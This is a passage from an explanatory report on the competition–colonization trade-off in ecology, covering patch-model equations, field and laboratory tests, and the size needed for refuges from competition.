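Suppose established adults cannot be displaced, a tenth of adults die each year in both species, and the stronger species alone would hold 90% of patches. The weaker species can then increase when rare if it sets about 1.4 times as many seeds as the stronger one. If the stronger species could displace adults, the weaker one would have to colonize ten times as fast. But if the weaker species sets more than about 1.7 times as many seeds, it fills so much of the landscape that the stronger species can no longer increase when rare. Protecting adults from displacement therefore makes it easier for the weaker species to persist but puts the stronger one at risk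 of exclusion. If the stronger species alone would hold only 50% of patches, the range for coexistence is very narrow, with the weaker species having to set between 4.9% and 5.4% more seeds.

The outcome can also depend on history. If adults of the weaker species live on average more than half a season longer than those of the stronger one, then for some seed outputs whichever species is common keeps the other out. For others, the two coexist only if the stronger species starts out common. Kisdi and Geritz modeled habitat loss in a case of this kind. The stronger species crashed instead of dwindling gradually, and restoring the habitat to its level just before the crash did not let it return. In the displacement model, by contrast, it could reinvade as soon as the habitat recovered past the threshold at which it had disappeared.

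This coexistence depends on very lopsided contests. Kisdi and Geritz modelled seedlings competing by weighted lottery, with 60% of the stronger species' adults and 90% of the weaker's surviving each year. Stable coexistence disappeared once a seed of the stronger species counted for about 100 or fewer of the weaker's seeds. They concluded that a short-lived superior competitor and a long-lived inferior one are unlikely to coexist in this way in nature.

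Yu and Wilson's own solution was to let the density of patches vary from place to place. Yu and colleagues applied the idea to ants that live in the hollow swellings of a small Amazonian tree, *Cordia nodosa*. Each tree has room for one colony, and an established colony keeps newcomers out. About 12% of *Azteca* colonies and 8% of *Allomerus* colonies die each year, so *Azteca* wins wherever its colonization rate is more than 1.5 times that of *Allomerus*. Its founding queens survive about half as often, and its colonies take longer to mature, so to reach that rate its queens must arrive roughly six times as often per colony as *Allomerus* queens. *Azteca* queens seem to fly farther, while *Allomerus* colonies produce more queens. *Azteca* can therefore win where trees are sparse and *Allomerus* where they are dense, and queens flying between these areas mix the two species locally.

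The ants differ in two stages of colonization, and neither is the better competitor everywhere. Yu and Wilson suspected that such trade-offs are far more common than the one between competing and colonizing. These trade-offs also change the effect of habitat loss. If coexistence depends on both dense and sparse areas, it matters which patches are destroyed as well as how many.

### Winning most contests instead of all of them

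Where displacement does occur, the patch model assumes that a very slightly better competitor takes patches just as quickly as a far better one. Adler and Mosquera (2000) questioned this in *Is Space Necessary?* and made the takeover rate depend on how much better the species is. The trade-off in their version is that better competitors go locally extinct at a higher rate, while all species colonize empty patches at the same rate, set to 1.

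In their model, a resident species that never dies out (m = 0) fills every patch. A slightly better competitor with a small m loses patches at the rate m and takes them from the resident at a rate of about k × m, where k measures how steeply takeover rises with the difference between the two species. It can therefore invade only if k exceeds 1. In simulations with a smooth takeover curve, two species coexisted for k between 1 and about 2, three for k up to about 2.8, and more at higher k. If even the smallest advantage brings the full takeover rate, k is infinite and any number of species can coexist.

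Adler and Mosquera got the same thresholds in a model of seeds competing in one well-mixed population with no patches. They concluded that the model's unlimited diversity comes from abrupt contests, in which any small advantage decides the winner, rather than from space. Real contests also depend on luck, such as who arrives first or which site is slightly damper, and luck blurs small differences in ability. Adler and Mosquera therefore expected this mechanism to support only a few species. That still leaves room for two if the chance of winning rises steeply enough with ability.

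Levine and Rees used plant data to estimate how lopsided competition is. Annual plants with small seeds make many of them, while large seeds give seedlings a head start. In a published experiment, the competitive effect of one species on another rose with the ratio of their seed weights to the power of about 0.62. Compared with a competitor of equal seed weight, a plant with seeds ten times heavier would therefore have about four times the effect, and one with seeds ten times lighter would still have about a quarter of the effect.

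Species cannot coexist in Levine and Rees's basic model, which assumes that a plant makes B/s seeds of weight s and that competitive effects follow the ratio of seed weights to the power k. The equations then reduce to one score per species, (B/s − 1)s^k, and the species with the highest score excludes the rest. Depending on the settings, the winner had the smallest, largest or intermediate seeds. No two species coexisted in 1,000 simulations of each setting. Dividing the landscape into 10,000 patches helped species coexist only when seed output was very low and contests were far more lopsided than the data suggested.

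When Levine and Rees made large seeds win every contest outright, an average of 6.4 species persisted, but the best competitor could barely sustain itself, with about 1.1 germinating seeds per plant. The large-seeded species were also the most common, whereas small-seeded annuals are the most common in nearly all the real communities they reviewed. Because Levine and Rees derived colonization rates from seed weights, they could not adjust the rates to fit the observed abundances, as Hastings and colleagues did.

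Differences in habitat solved both problems. An average of 6.9 species coexisted when some ground was too stressful for the larger-seeded species, and 14.1 when each species was the best competitor somewhere. Small-seeded species were the most common in both cases, because they scatter so many seeds that some grow even where the species could not last without new arrivals. But the stressful ground helped only when the large-seeded species would have won elsewhere. Where competition was weak and seed output low, the smallest-seeded species was already winning, so the stressful ground did nothing for its competitors.

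The evidence on lopsidedness comes from a five-week experiment on perennials, in which seed weight explained only about a fifth of the variation in competitive effects. The patterns in the field could also come from disturbed communities caught partway through exclusion. In the basic model too, small-seeded species were the most common after three simulated years, well before exclusion was complete. But Levine and Rees doubt that this explains communities that keep the same pattern year after year.

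### Partial pre-emption

An adult may be neither helpless nor invulnerable. In 2006 Calcagno, Mouquet and colleagues, in *Coexistence in a metacommunity*, added partial pre-emption to the trade-off, so that whoever holds a patch has some chance of keeping a better competitor out. Let q be the chance that a propagule of species 1 takes a patch of species 2 when it lands there. With a strict hierarchy and equal local extinction rates, the two-species equations become

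dp₁/dt = c₁p₁(1 − p₁ − p₂) + q c₁p₁p₂ − mp₁

dp₂/dt = c₂p₂(1 − p₁ − p₂) − q c₁p₁p₂ − mp₂.

Setting q = 1 gives the original model, and q = 0 gives complete pre-emption. Species 2 increases when rare if

c₂/c₁ > 1 + q p₁*/(1 − p₁*),

where p₁* is the occupancy of species 1 alone. This is a limit to similarity, because species 2 has to be sufficiently faster than species 1. Pre-emption lowers it. But species 1 now notices species 2, and if q is less than m/c₁, it increases when rare only if

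c₂/c₁ < (1 − q)/(1 − q c₁/m).

Calcagno and colleagues call this kind of upper bound a limit to dissimilarity. If species 2 spreads too fast, it holds so many patches that its stronger competitor cannot get in. The limits below are for species 1 of the running example, which holds half the landscape when alone.

| Chance of taking an occupied patch (q) | Colonization advantage that allows coexistence (c₂/c₁) |
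|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1.125 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 to 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 to 3 |
| 0.5 | above 1.5 |
| 1 | above 2 |

In the running example, species 2 spreads four times as fast as species 1. The two coexist if q is 0.5 or more, but species 2 excludes species 1 if q is 0.4.

Calcagno and colleagues found that pre-emption can make coexistence more likely overall, which surprised them after Yu and Wilson's result. This happens when species are not strongly limited in their ability to colonize and the hierarchy is less than strict. But a less strict hierarchy by itself makes coexistence less likely, and impossible below a minimum colonization rate.

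The ecologist Frederick Adler illustrated the gain in coexistence, using trade-offs he chose himself, in *Commentary on Calcagno et al. (2006)*, published the same year. Two species drawn at random coexisted with a probability of 0.284 when the chance of takeover was at most 0.1, but only 0.115 when it could reach 1. He warned that the result depends on how the species are drawn, and that a method favouring slow colonizers would reverse it. Calcagno and colleagues agreed in their rejoinder that nobody knows how colonization rates are distributed among natural immigrants. Pre-emption therefore does not rule out the trade-off, but whether it helps species coexist in a given place depends on which species can arrive there.

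### Growing faster while the ground is bare

Even a superior competitor that always wins needs time to displace a weaker one. At Cedar Creek, ragweed reaches ploughed fields before little bluestem and at first outgrows it, then dies out as the grass uses up the soil nitrogen. In *Models Suggesting Field Experiments to Test Two Hypotheses Explaining Successional Diversity*, Pacala and Rees (1998) distinguished two advantages that ragweed has here. The first is reaching empty ground sooner, which is the colonizing advantage in the patch model. The second, which they called the successional niche, is growing fast while resources are plentiful, even with the stronger competitor already there.

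They added it to the patch model by letting the two species share a patch until species 1 excludes species 2, which happens at a rate g. Species 2 can also enter patches that species 1 has only recently colonized. With equal local extinction rates, species 2 persists if

c₂/c₁ > c₁(g + m)² / (m[(g + c₁)(g + m) + c₁(c₁ − m)]).

With instant exclusion, this is the usual threshold of c₁/m, or 2 in the running example. If exclusion takes five years on average, the threshold falls to about 1.3. At ten years, which is also the average time between disturbances of a patch, it is exactly 1, so species 2 needs no colonization advantage. At 20 years it is 0.78, and species 2 can persist even as the worse colonizer. *Spatially Realistic Plant Metapopulation Models and the Colonization-Competition Trade-Off* reports a similar result from a more detailed plant model, in which the weaker competitor no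 longer had to be the better colonizer once displacement wasn't instant.

Both mechanisms produce an early species that gives way to a late one, so you can't tell them apart by watching a field fill up. Pacala and Rees proposed two experiments. The first is to sow the plots heavily with seeds of both species. If the early species persists only by getting there first, it will disappear, because the late species is now everywhere from the start. The second is to keep removing the early species wherever the two grow together. If the late species then takes nearly every site, the successional niche was the main reason the early one persisted.

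Which mechanism is at work matters for conservation, because habitat loss leaves an extinction debt under a pure trade-off. In a pure successional niche, seeds of every species reach every site, so habitat loss causes no extinctions until seeds become limiting. Pacala and Rees expected many communities to combine both mechanisms. They suspected that small gaps, such as the space left by one dead tree, mostly favour the successional niche, because seeds or saplings of the late species are usually already there. A landslide or years of ploughing destroys those seeds and saplings too, which gives fast colonizers a head start.

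### Species that escape the trade-off

All the species discussed so far face a trade-off between competitive ability and something else. Catford, Bode and Tilman (2018), in *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*, asked what happens when one species escapes that trade-off. They started from the hypothesis that similar species everywhere face the same trade-offs, which might explain why past migrations between continents caused few extinctions through competition. Human introductions can break that pattern. People repeatedly sow pasture grasses and garden plants, which shed seed into nearby wild vegetation however rare they are there. People also move plants without their pests. Among 473 European plants that have spread in the United States, the average species carries 84% fewer kinds of fungi there than at home.

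In the patch model, seeds from outside add a constant supply h to the invader's own propagules, and freedom from pests lowers its local extinction rate m. Either change can eliminate a weaker competitor without making the invader any better at winning a contest. Suppose species 1 in the running example is the invader. Species 2, with c₂ = 0.8, can persist only while species 1 holds less than about 65% of patches, and an h of about 0.054 per year pushes species 1 past that point. Without outside seeds, species 2 still dies out if species 1's m falls from 0.1 to below 0.06 while species 2's stays at 0.1.

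Catford and colleagues simulated this in 250 communities of 20 coexisting species. They chose one member as the invader and gave it outside seeds or a lower death rate. As with any new arrival in the patch model, only worse competitors suffered, especially those that colonized about as fast as the invader. The supply of outside seed is measured by h, and an h of 0.1 is enough to colonize a tenth of an empty plot. In one community, where the invader ranked tenth, an h of 0.025 eliminated three of the ten species below it, 0.05 eliminated five and 0.1 eliminated seven.

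Extra disturbance generally made the losses larger and faster. But an invader at the top of the hierarchy did less damage under heavy disturbance, because it colonized too slowly to keep up with the disturbance unless enough seed arrived from outside.

The extinctions are slow, and Catford and colleagues cite predictions that they occur tens to hundreds of generations after an invasion begins. In the running example, species 2 would halve only about every 41 years if h were 0.06, just past the threshold. Even a temporary burst of outside seed depressed native species for many generations in the simulations, though most could eventually recover.

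Catford and colleagues note that most introduced species never become dominant and that known global extinctions of this kind are rare. They think many may still come, since most introductions have happened in the last 200 years. Their simulations assume that better competitors can displace adults from their patches. The researchers expect that if adults could hold their patches, outside seed would help an invader even more, perhaps enough for it to exclude better competitors.

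## Evidence for the trade-off in nature and the laboratory

A study can show that better competitors colonize more slowly, that this trade-off is strong enough to permit coexistence, or that it is what maintains coexistence in a particular community. Most tests stop at the correlation. Even where the correlation exists, the weaker species may colonize too slowly to persist, like the one in the running example that spread 50% faster than its competitor and died out anyway. If it does colonize fast enough, it may still be persisting for another reason, such as using a different food or kind of soil. Measuring the species' abundances settles none of this, because the patch model can fit any set of abundances.

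### Are better competitors slower colonizers?

The clearest correlation comes from organisms like those Gause used. Cadotte, Mai and colleagues (2006), in *On Testing the Competition-Colonization Trade-Off in a Multispecies Assemblage*, compared eleven species of protozoa and two of rotifers, microscopic many-celled animals. To measure colonization, they used narrow tubes to connect five bottles of nutrient solution in a ring, put 25 to 60 individuals of one species into one bottle, and checked every week which bottles it had reached. The fastest species reached all five within a week, and the slowest took more than five weeks. To measure competition, they kept every possible pair of species, 78 in all, in jars for eight weeks, then ranked each species by how often it survived and how often its partner died out. Better colonizers tended to be worse competitors, with a correlation of −0.74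 between the two rankings across the 13 species.

The species came from ponds, other laboratories and a commercial supplier, and had lived in isolation for at least 1,000 generations, so they had not recently evolved the trade-off in response to one another. Their mixed origin also avoids a problem with surveys of natural communities, where species that are bad at both competing and colonizing have mostly died out. Their loss alone can produce a negative correlation between the two abilities among the species that remain.

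The trend does not hold for every pair. Gause's two species were among the 13, and *P. aurelia* ranked above *P. caudatum* in both colonization and competition. *P. aurelia* reached all five bottles in two weeks, while *P. caudatum* took three. It also did better in the jars, although the uncertainty ranges for competition overlap. So *P. caudatum* could not make up for losing to *P. aurelia* by spreading faster.

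The correlation also doesn't show that the weaker competitors would persist. In an earlier experiment with these animals, Cadotte varied how easily they could move between bottles. Some movement let more species survive, but it mostly benefited species in the middle of the ranking, and the best colonizers eventually lost out. Cadotte and colleagues suspect this happened because no disturbance ever emptied a bottle. The patch model predicts the same outcome for an undisturbed landscape.

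Field results are more mixed. Bin, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the competition-colonization trade-off and its correlations with functional trait variations*, studied 13 tree species in 20 hectares of subtropical forest in southern China. They used seeds caught in 149 traps over ten years to estimate how long a single mother tree would take to get a seed into a 10-by-10-metre gap somewhere in the plot. They measured competitive ability by how well a tree survived when larger neighbours crowded it, and compared the species at trunk diameters of 5, 10 and 20 centimetres. The correlation was negative at all three sizes, but every confidence interval included zero.

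The researchers then analysed seed number and dispersal distance separately. Seed number was not clearly related to competitive ability. Species whose seeds more often travelled beyond 50 metres survived crowding less well, but the correlation was significant only for trees with the thinnest trunks.

The choice of species may have hidden part of the pattern. The plot holds 210 species, and the 13 chosen were those with at least 250 seeds caught across at least 20 traps. This leaves out species that scatter few seeds, which a trade-off predicts to be strong competitors.

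Results from other plant studies also conflict. Bin and colleagues cite work on ten tree species in Puerto Rico that found a trade-off between competitive ability and both seed number and dispersal distance. Jakobsson and Eriksson studied 15 wind-dispersed plants of the daisy family and found a trade-off when they measured dispersal by how slowly the seeds fall, but not when they combined dispersal with seed number. *Competition–colonisation trade‐offs are found among but not within wind‐dispersed Pinus species* (Wyse and Hulme, 2022) reports a trade-off between pine species but not between individuals of the same species.

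Ecologists disagree about what one well-known experiment found. *Seed mass and the competition-colonization trade-off* (Turnbull, Rees and Crawley, 1999) reported the results of sowing seeds of different sizes, a method that suits the question because it removes the better colonizers' head start. Bin and colleagues count the experiment among those that found the expected negative correlation, and Yu and colleagues cite it as an exception to a generally ambiguous record. Cadotte and colleagues list it among the studies that failed to detect the trade-off. The three groups may have had different claims in mind. Large seeds can beat small ones without winning often enough to produce coexistence, which is roughly what Levine and Rees concluded about annual plants.

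### What the tests measure

Ferzoco and McCauley (2023), in *Breaking down the components of the competition‐colonization trade‐off*, describe the evidence as mixed and argue that tests of the trade-off have been misdirected. They propose a framework for improving these tests by separating competitive and colonizing ability into their components.

To colonize a patch, a species has to produce propagules, get them there and establish a population. Cadotte and colleagues complain that most studies measure only the journey, often by looking at seeds, and call the result colonization. Bin and colleagues deliberately leave out establishment, because in a forest a seedling's survival depends on competition. In the bottle experiment, a species counts as a colonizer only once its population is large enough to show up in a small sample. Early growth therefore counts towards colonization in the bottle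 experiment and towards competition in the forest study, so the same species could show a trade-off under one definition and none under the other. In the patch model, c covers every step up to a newly occupied patch, so seed counts and travel distances capture only part of it.

Competition is just as hard to measure. The model requires data on which species ends up with a patch when both reach it, and how quickly. Survival in a crowded forest is only an indirect measure of this. Recording presence or absence after eight weeks shows which species were eliminated, but not which have fallen to a tenth of their usual numbers and are still declining.

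In studies of ants, the choice of measure can matter a lot. Ecologists have long looked for a trade-off in ants between dominating food and finding it first, which resembles the competition–colonization trade-off. Nelson and Mooney (2025), in *Different Aspects of Dominance Are Not Equivalent When Testing for Trade‐Offs in Ant Communities*, conclude that this trade-off plays little role in most ant communities. They recommend that future studies measure how competition affects the survival, growth and reproduction of colonies, and that they include competition for nesting space, which has received much less attention than competition for food and is closer to what the patch model describes.

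### When competitors change the colonization rate

The tests so far give each species a fixed colonization rate, usually measured or calculated for that species alone. Jeganmohan, Tucker and Cadotte (2014), in *Colonization Rates in a Metacommunity Altered by Competition*, checked whether the rate stays the same when competitors are present. They connected six bottles in a row and timed how long three ciliates (single-celled organisms that swim with tiny hairs) and a rotifer took to reach the last one. They tested each species alone, two of the ciliates together, and all four species together.

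Two of the four species spread faster when competitors were present. *Colpidium*, a fast colonizer and poor competitor, reached the last bottle soonest with one competitor, but three competitors together did not speed it up. *Philodina*, a rotifer and strong competitor, was the slowest colonizer, taking up to 66 days alone. It spread significantly faster when all the others were present. The other two species showed no significant change.

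These results come from few runs, only six for *Philodina*. *Colpidium*'s competitor also eats other single-celled animals, so *Colpidium* may have been fleeing a predator. But if the effect is real, it undermines the idea that competitive ability and colonization rate are two separate, fixed traits of a species.

Spreading faster near a competitor could also change which species persist. In the patch model, species 2 needs a colonization rate above c₁²/m, a threshold that rises with the square of the stronger species' rate. If species 1 in the running example spread 20% faster when species 2 was present, c₁ would rise from 0.2 to 0.24 and the threshold for species 2 from 0.4 to 0.576. A researcher who had measured each species alone and found c₂ = 0.5 would predict coexistence, but species 2 would die out. If only species 2 sped up, the same measurements could make its prospects look worse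 than they are. Jeganmohan and colleagues could not say whether such changes would move a species along the trade-off or just make all species spread faster.

### Is the trade-off strong enough?

In *Ecological succession and the competition-colonization trade-off in microbial communities* (2022), Wetherington, Nagy and colleagues built chips with 85 tiny chambers in a row, joined by narrow corridors. They introduced two bacteria, *Escherichia coli* at one end and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* at the other, and photographed 72 of these landscapes every ten minutes for 48 hours. *E. coli* spread first. *P. aeruginosa* followed and held roughly 80% of the occupied space about 12 hours after the start. Its share then settled at about 65%. In shaken flasks, where there was no space to escape into, *P. aeruginosa* took over completely within about 36 hours, even when *E. coli* started with ten times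 as many cells.

Space let the weaker species last longer, but not in the way the patch model describes. Clumps of *E. coli* blocked the corridors and held *P. aeruginosa* back, which is a form of pre-emption. Waves of *P. aeruginosa* eventually broke through, so Wetherington and colleagues call the coexistence transient. Separate chambers weren't essential either, since both species were still present in similar amounts after 48 hours in chips with one long chamber and no corridors.

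They also simulated two species whose colonization rates differed by 20%. The stronger competitor drove the weaker one out when blocking reduced each species' spread into the other's ground by 20%, but both persisted when blocking reduced that spread by 70%. The outcome therefore depended on how well occupants could defend their ground, as in Calcagno and colleagues' model.

Parasites provide a natural system much closer to the patch model. More than a dozen species of trematodes, which are parasitic flatworms, live together in California's salt marshes, where they infect the California horn snail. Each snail is a patch, and the parasites form a dominance hierarchy inside it. Mordecai, Jaramillo and Ashford (2012) presented early results at a conference under the title *Competition – colonization tradeoffs promote coexistence in salt marsh trematode parasites*.

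The full study, *The role of competition–colonization tradeoffs and spatial heterogeneity in promoting trematode coexistence* (Mordecai, Jaramillo and colleagues, 2016), reached a more guarded conclusion. Mordecai and colleagues examined whether the trade-off among the snails' parasites is strong enough to explain why so many species coexist. They found little evidence on this question from any natural system. They extended the patch model so that each parasite could be more common in some places than in others. A weak competitor could then benefit if it was common where the stronger ones were scarce. With values estimated for the real parasites, this separation could help some rare species but was too weak to explain most of the diversity. They concluded that the trade-off exists but that several mechanisms together explain the diversity.

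Hastings and colleagues describe the trade-off as at least a partial explanation in this case, and suggest revisiting the snails with their backwards calculation. That would be informative only if the calculated rates matched rates measured in the field.

### What keeps the species together

To show that a trade-off maintains a community, ecologists also have to rule out the alternatives. The most thorough attempt studied the two groups of ants that share *Cordia nodosa* trees in Peru. Yu and colleagues counted newly arrived queens at 10 places and established colonies at 12. *Azteca* made up a smaller share of both where trees were denser. Its share of queens fell faster than its share of colonies, so each *Azteca* colony placed more queens, relative to each *Allomerus* colony, where trees were sparse. They calculated from these counts and from measured survival and growth that *Azteca*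 should exclude *Allomerus* below about 46 trees per hectare and lose to it above that.

They then considered several rival explanations:

- Competition between young queens could matter only if both kinds settled on the same sapling and survived. Queens of both kinds had reached 22% of the colonized saplings, but so few survive that fewer than 1% of saplings could have seen such a contest.
- Established colonies did not displace each other. Yu and colleagues tied *Azteca* trees to neighbouring *Allomerus* trees 25 times, and no colony invaded the other tree.
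- The ants did not take turns. *Azteca*'s share of arriving queens fell somewhat in the rainy season at three of the four places sampled in both seasons, but the balance never reversed.
- Gaps in the forest do favour *Azteca*, because a beetle kills many *Allomerus* colonies there. But a bamboo forest where gaps open often had few *Azteca* colonies, as its dense host trees would predict.

This is good evidence that variation in tree density permits coexistence, and reasonable evidence that it maintains it. However, Yu and colleagues did not measure how many queens fly between sites, although their model predicted coexistence over a wide range of values. The evidence that *Azteca* queens fly farther is mainly their larger size and an experiment too small to be conclusive. The model also predicts fewer *Azteca* colonies in dense stands than there are. Most importantly, this trade-off is not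 the one in the patch model.

A more recent test treats people as the habitat patches. In *Residence-colonization trade-off and niche differentiation enable coexistence of Escherichia coli phylogroups*, Morel-Journel, Lehtinen and colleagues (2025) followed gut bacteria in 46 healthy adults in the Paris area for about four months and analysed similar records from eight adults in the United States over 8 to 28 months. Major lineages of *E. coli* that colonized new people quickly tended to stay for a short time, while slow colonizers could stay for years. The rank correlation between the two abilities was −0.62 in France and −0.78 in the United States. Records from 130 Swedish infants showed the same pattern.

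This trade-off is between arriving and staying, so a higher c in the patch model comes with a higher m. Morel-Journel and colleagues modeled the bacteria spreading from person to person and found that, if lineages differ in no other way, the one with the highest ratio of colonization to clearance (the rate at which strains disappear from people) excludes the rest. The trade-off makes these ratios similar, so it is only an equalizing mechanism in Chesson's sense. Ontiveros, Capitán and colleagues (2023) treat a similar trade-off the same way in *Colonization–persistence trade-offs in natural bacterial communities*.

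Something besides the trade-off has to stabilize the community, and the gut records suggest that it is stronger competition within lineages. In the French data, each additional strain from a different lineage divided a strain's expected stay by about 1.45, while each additional strain from its own lineage divided it by about 2.1. In the American data, the figures were 1.7 and 5.1. Strains therefore compete hardest with others of their own lineage, which gives a rare lineage an advantage. In the simulations, coexistence was stable only when the model included this extra competition within lineages.

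None of these studies shows that the trade-off between competing and colonizing, in the form that Hastings and Tilman modelled, maintains coexistence in a natural community. The trematode evidence comes closest, but there other mechanisms are also needed. The evidence from ants is stronger, but it supports a different trade-off. A convincing demonstration could use the heavy sowing that Pacala and Rees proposed, repeated every year for long enough to see whether the weaker species disappears. For trees that would take centuries, so demonstrations are scarce partly because of time and money. There is still decent evidence that the trade-off in the patch model occurs in some communities, but very little that it is enough on its own to maintain coexistence.

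## Refuges from competition: how large, how connected, how lasting

A refuge spares the weaker competitor from having to colonize new habitat faster than its rival only if the refuge sustains enough of the weaker species' population. Refuges tend to be small and scattered, and the stronger competitor may enter them later.

A refuge is absolute if the superior competitor cannot occupy it, however many of its propagules land there. Skellam's poor habitat was an absolute refuge, because the stronger species could not replace itself there even when alone. A refuge is conditional if the superior competitor could live there but does not, because it has not arrived or because something or someone keeps it out. In some cities, for instance, native ants persist in places where an invasive ant has failed to spread, and pest control may be part of the reason. If it is, their refuge will last only as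 long as the pest control does.

A survey can't distinguish the two kinds of refuge, because the weaker species lives alone in both. To tell them apart, an ecologist would have to introduce the stronger species and see whether it establishes itself, and even that would only show what happens under present conditions.

### Barnacles on the upper shore

In 1961 the American ecologist Joseph Connell published the best-known experiment on a refuge from competition. He worked on the Isle of Cumbrae in Scotland, where two species of barnacle live in separate bands on the rocks, with adult *Chthamalus stellatus* high on the shore and adult *Balanus balanoides* below them. Young *Chthamalus* also settle among the *Balanus*, but few reach adulthood there.

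Connell considered several reasons why *Chthamalus* might die lower on the shore. They spend more time under water there, a predatory snail hunts there, and *Balanus* crowds them. He mapped individual barnacles and followed them for a year. He kept some *Chthamalus* free of contact with *Balanus* and caged others to keep the snails out. Those without *Balanus* neighbours survived very well at every level of the shore, so being under water wasn't killing them. The cages made little difference. *Balanus* settled more densely, grew faster, and smothered, undercut or crushed the *Chthamalus* beside it. The *Chthamalus* that survived a year of crowding were smaller, and smaller barnacles produce fewer offspring.

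*Chthamalus* can therefore live throughout *Balanus*'s zone and also above it, where *Balanus* cannot survive the long exposure to air. Ecologists call this an included niche, because the inferior competitor tolerates all the conditions that the superior one does, and others besides. Those other conditions give the inferior competitor a refuge. If the superior competitor is also the more tolerant, the inferior one has no refuge and needs some other way to persist.

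Connell's removals show directly that competition sets the lower edge of *Chthamalus*'s band. The evidence for what sets the upper edge of *Balanus*'s band is different. Connell concluded from his own and other studies that physical conditions probably set most upper limits on the shore. The upper shore is an absolute refuge only if physical conditions set the upper limit of *Balanus*.

Barnacle larvae drift in the sea before they settle, so adults on the upper shore also supply larvae to the lower shore, where most of them die. A refuge that exports offspring can keep a species present well beyond its borders, but it loses offspring that could have refilled it.

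### How large a refuge has to be

The patch model gives a minimum refuge size if a share r of all patches is an absolute refuge and both species' propagules scatter evenly over the whole landscape. The derivation below is this report's own. Everything outside the refuge works as in Hastings's two-species model, with the same local extinction rate m for both species.

Propagules of species 1 that land in the refuge die. For species 1, the refuge might as well be a car park, and its equilibrium is the one it has when a share r of the habitat has been destroyed:

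p₁* = 1 − r − m/c₁.

Species 1 persists as long as r is less than 1 − m/c₁. Ordinary ground without species 1 then makes up 1 − r − p₁* of the landscape, which equals m/c₁ whatever the size of the refuge.

Now follow one propagule of species 2 while that species is rare:

- With probability r it lands in the refuge, where nothing but local extinction threatens it. The population it founds lasts 1/m years on average.
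- With probability m/c₁ it lands on a vacant ordinary patch. The population there faces both local extinction, at the rate m, and displacement, at the rate c₁p₁*. The two add up to c₁(1 − r), so it lasts 1/[c₁(1 − r)] years on average.
- Otherwise it lands on species 1 and dies.

On average, then, a propagule leads to r/m + m/[c₁²(1 − r)] years of occupancy. During each of those years the occupied patch sends out c₂ new propagules. Species 2 increases when rare if each propagule leads to more than one successor, that is, if

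c₂[r/m + m/(c₁²(1 − r))] > 1.

Without a refuge, r = 0 and the condition reduces to the familiar c₂ > c₁²/m. Because species 2 does not affect species 1, the two species coexist stably whenever the condition holds and species 1 can persist.

In the running example, m is 0.1 and c₁ is 0.2. Suppose species 2 loses every contest and also has a colonization rate of 0.2, so it spreads no faster than species 1. It then needs a refuge covering about 19% of the landscape to persist. Without a refuge, it would need to spread twice as fast as species 1.

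A refuge covering 19% of the landscape is not enough to support species 2 alone. Only about 38% of each propagule's successors come from the refuge. The other 62% come from ordinary patches, which species 2 holds for a few years until species 1 displaces it or the patch empties. The refuge also makes the ordinary patches safer for species 2, because species 1 loses the propagules that land in the refuge and holds 31% of the landscape instead of 50%.

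With a refuge of 30%, species 1 holds 20% of the landscape and species 2 about 19%. Slightly more than half of species 2's patches lie outside the refuge, but without the refuge the species would die out everywhere. An ecologist who mapped the patches might wrongly conclude that species 2 is doing well in ordinary habitat and barely needs the refuge.

The ordinary ground contributes much less when a stronger competitor fills it. When c₁ is large, the second term in the bracket almost vanishes, and the condition becomes roughly r > m/c₂. The refuge then has to support the weaker species on its own, so m/c₂ is also the least habitat the species could live on without a competitor. The table gives the refuge needed for m = 0.1.

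| Colonization rate of species 2 (c₂) | If species 1 would hold 50% of a landscape without refuges | If species 1 would hold 90% | Approximation m/c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | none | 11% | 12.5% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 32% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 19% | 48% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 31% | 64% | 67% |

A species that colonizes faster can persist with a smaller refuge. One that spreads eight times as fast as its patches fall empty needs a refuge covering at most about an eighth of the landscape, while one that spreads only twice as fast may need half.

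How much a refuge contributes also depends on how much of the population lives in it. Kortessis and Chesson (2014), in *Spatial variation can boost temporal storage through spatial refuges*, modelled species that rely on good years to make up for bad ones. Refuges helped most when individuals were concentrated in places where good conditions boosted them strongly and competition affected them little. They suggest that experiments could estimate this for a given species from how density and sensitivity to competition vary together across sites.

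### Where the propagules land

Real refuges are often far smaller than the minimum sizes in the table. Serpentine, a rock that weathers into thin, infertile soil often rich in toxic metals, covers less than 2% of California, according to *Soil and Biota of Serpentine*, yet plants that grow only on it make up more than 10% of the plant species unique to the state. Most of their seeds fall near the parent plant, so most seeds from a serpentine outcrop land on serpentine. If the seeds instead scattered evenly over California, a plant would have to colonize more than fifty times as fast as its patches fall empty to persist on a refuge of 2%.

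The patch model can allow for this. Suppose a share s of species 2's propagules always stays in the refuge they came from, and the rest scatter evenly. If species 1 fills nearly everything else, species 2 persists if

c₂[s + (1 − s)r] > m.

With c₂ = 0.2 and m = 0.1, the refuge has to cover half the landscape if no propagules stay in it, a third if 25% stay, and a sixth if 40% stay. If at least 50% stay, a refuge of any size is enough, at least in a model that ignores chance.

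Local dispersal by the stronger species increases the size of the refuge the weaker one needs. In the example where both species have a rate of 0.2, a 19% refuge was enough partly because some of species 1's propagules landed there and were lost. If all of species 1's propagules land on ground it can use, while those of species 2 still scatter evenly, the refuge has to cover a third of the landscape. The weaker species therefore does best when its own propagules stay near home and its rival's scatter widely.

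Models that follow populations inside each patch give similar results. In 2001 Priyanga Amarasekare and Roger Nisbet modelled two habitats joined by dispersal. The superior competitor could not colonize one of them, and immigrants from this refuge could sustain the inferior competitor in the shared habitat, so the two species coexisted even there. But when the superior competitor's advantage was very large, coexistence broke down if the inferior competitor's dispersal rate exceeded a critical value, because too many individuals left the refuge for a habitat where they did badly.

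*Spatial Heterogeneity in Soil Microbes Alters Outcomes of Plant Competition* reports a similar result for a native plant that depends on soil microbes and an introduced one that does not. The two coexisted when both dispersed slowly, but either plant was excluded if it dispersed faster. This contradicts the competition–colonization trade-off, in which the weaker species survives by dispersing widely. That species has no refuge and must keep moving to stay ahead of its competitor, whereas a species with a small refuge loses by moving too much.

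### Too small or too isolated

The formulas above treat the number of patches as infinite, so a population that should grow always does. In a small refuge, all the patches can soon fall empty by chance. If patches fall empty independently, a species with a colonization rate of 0.2 and a local extinction rate of 0.1 that starts in half the patches of a closed refuge lasts on average about 130 years with 10 patches, 680 years with 20, and 20,000 years with 40.

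A refuge's expected lifetime therefore falls steeply as the refuge shrinks. Halving its area, from 40 patches to 20, cuts that lifetime by about 97%. A fire or disease that strikes several patches at once would shorten all of these times.

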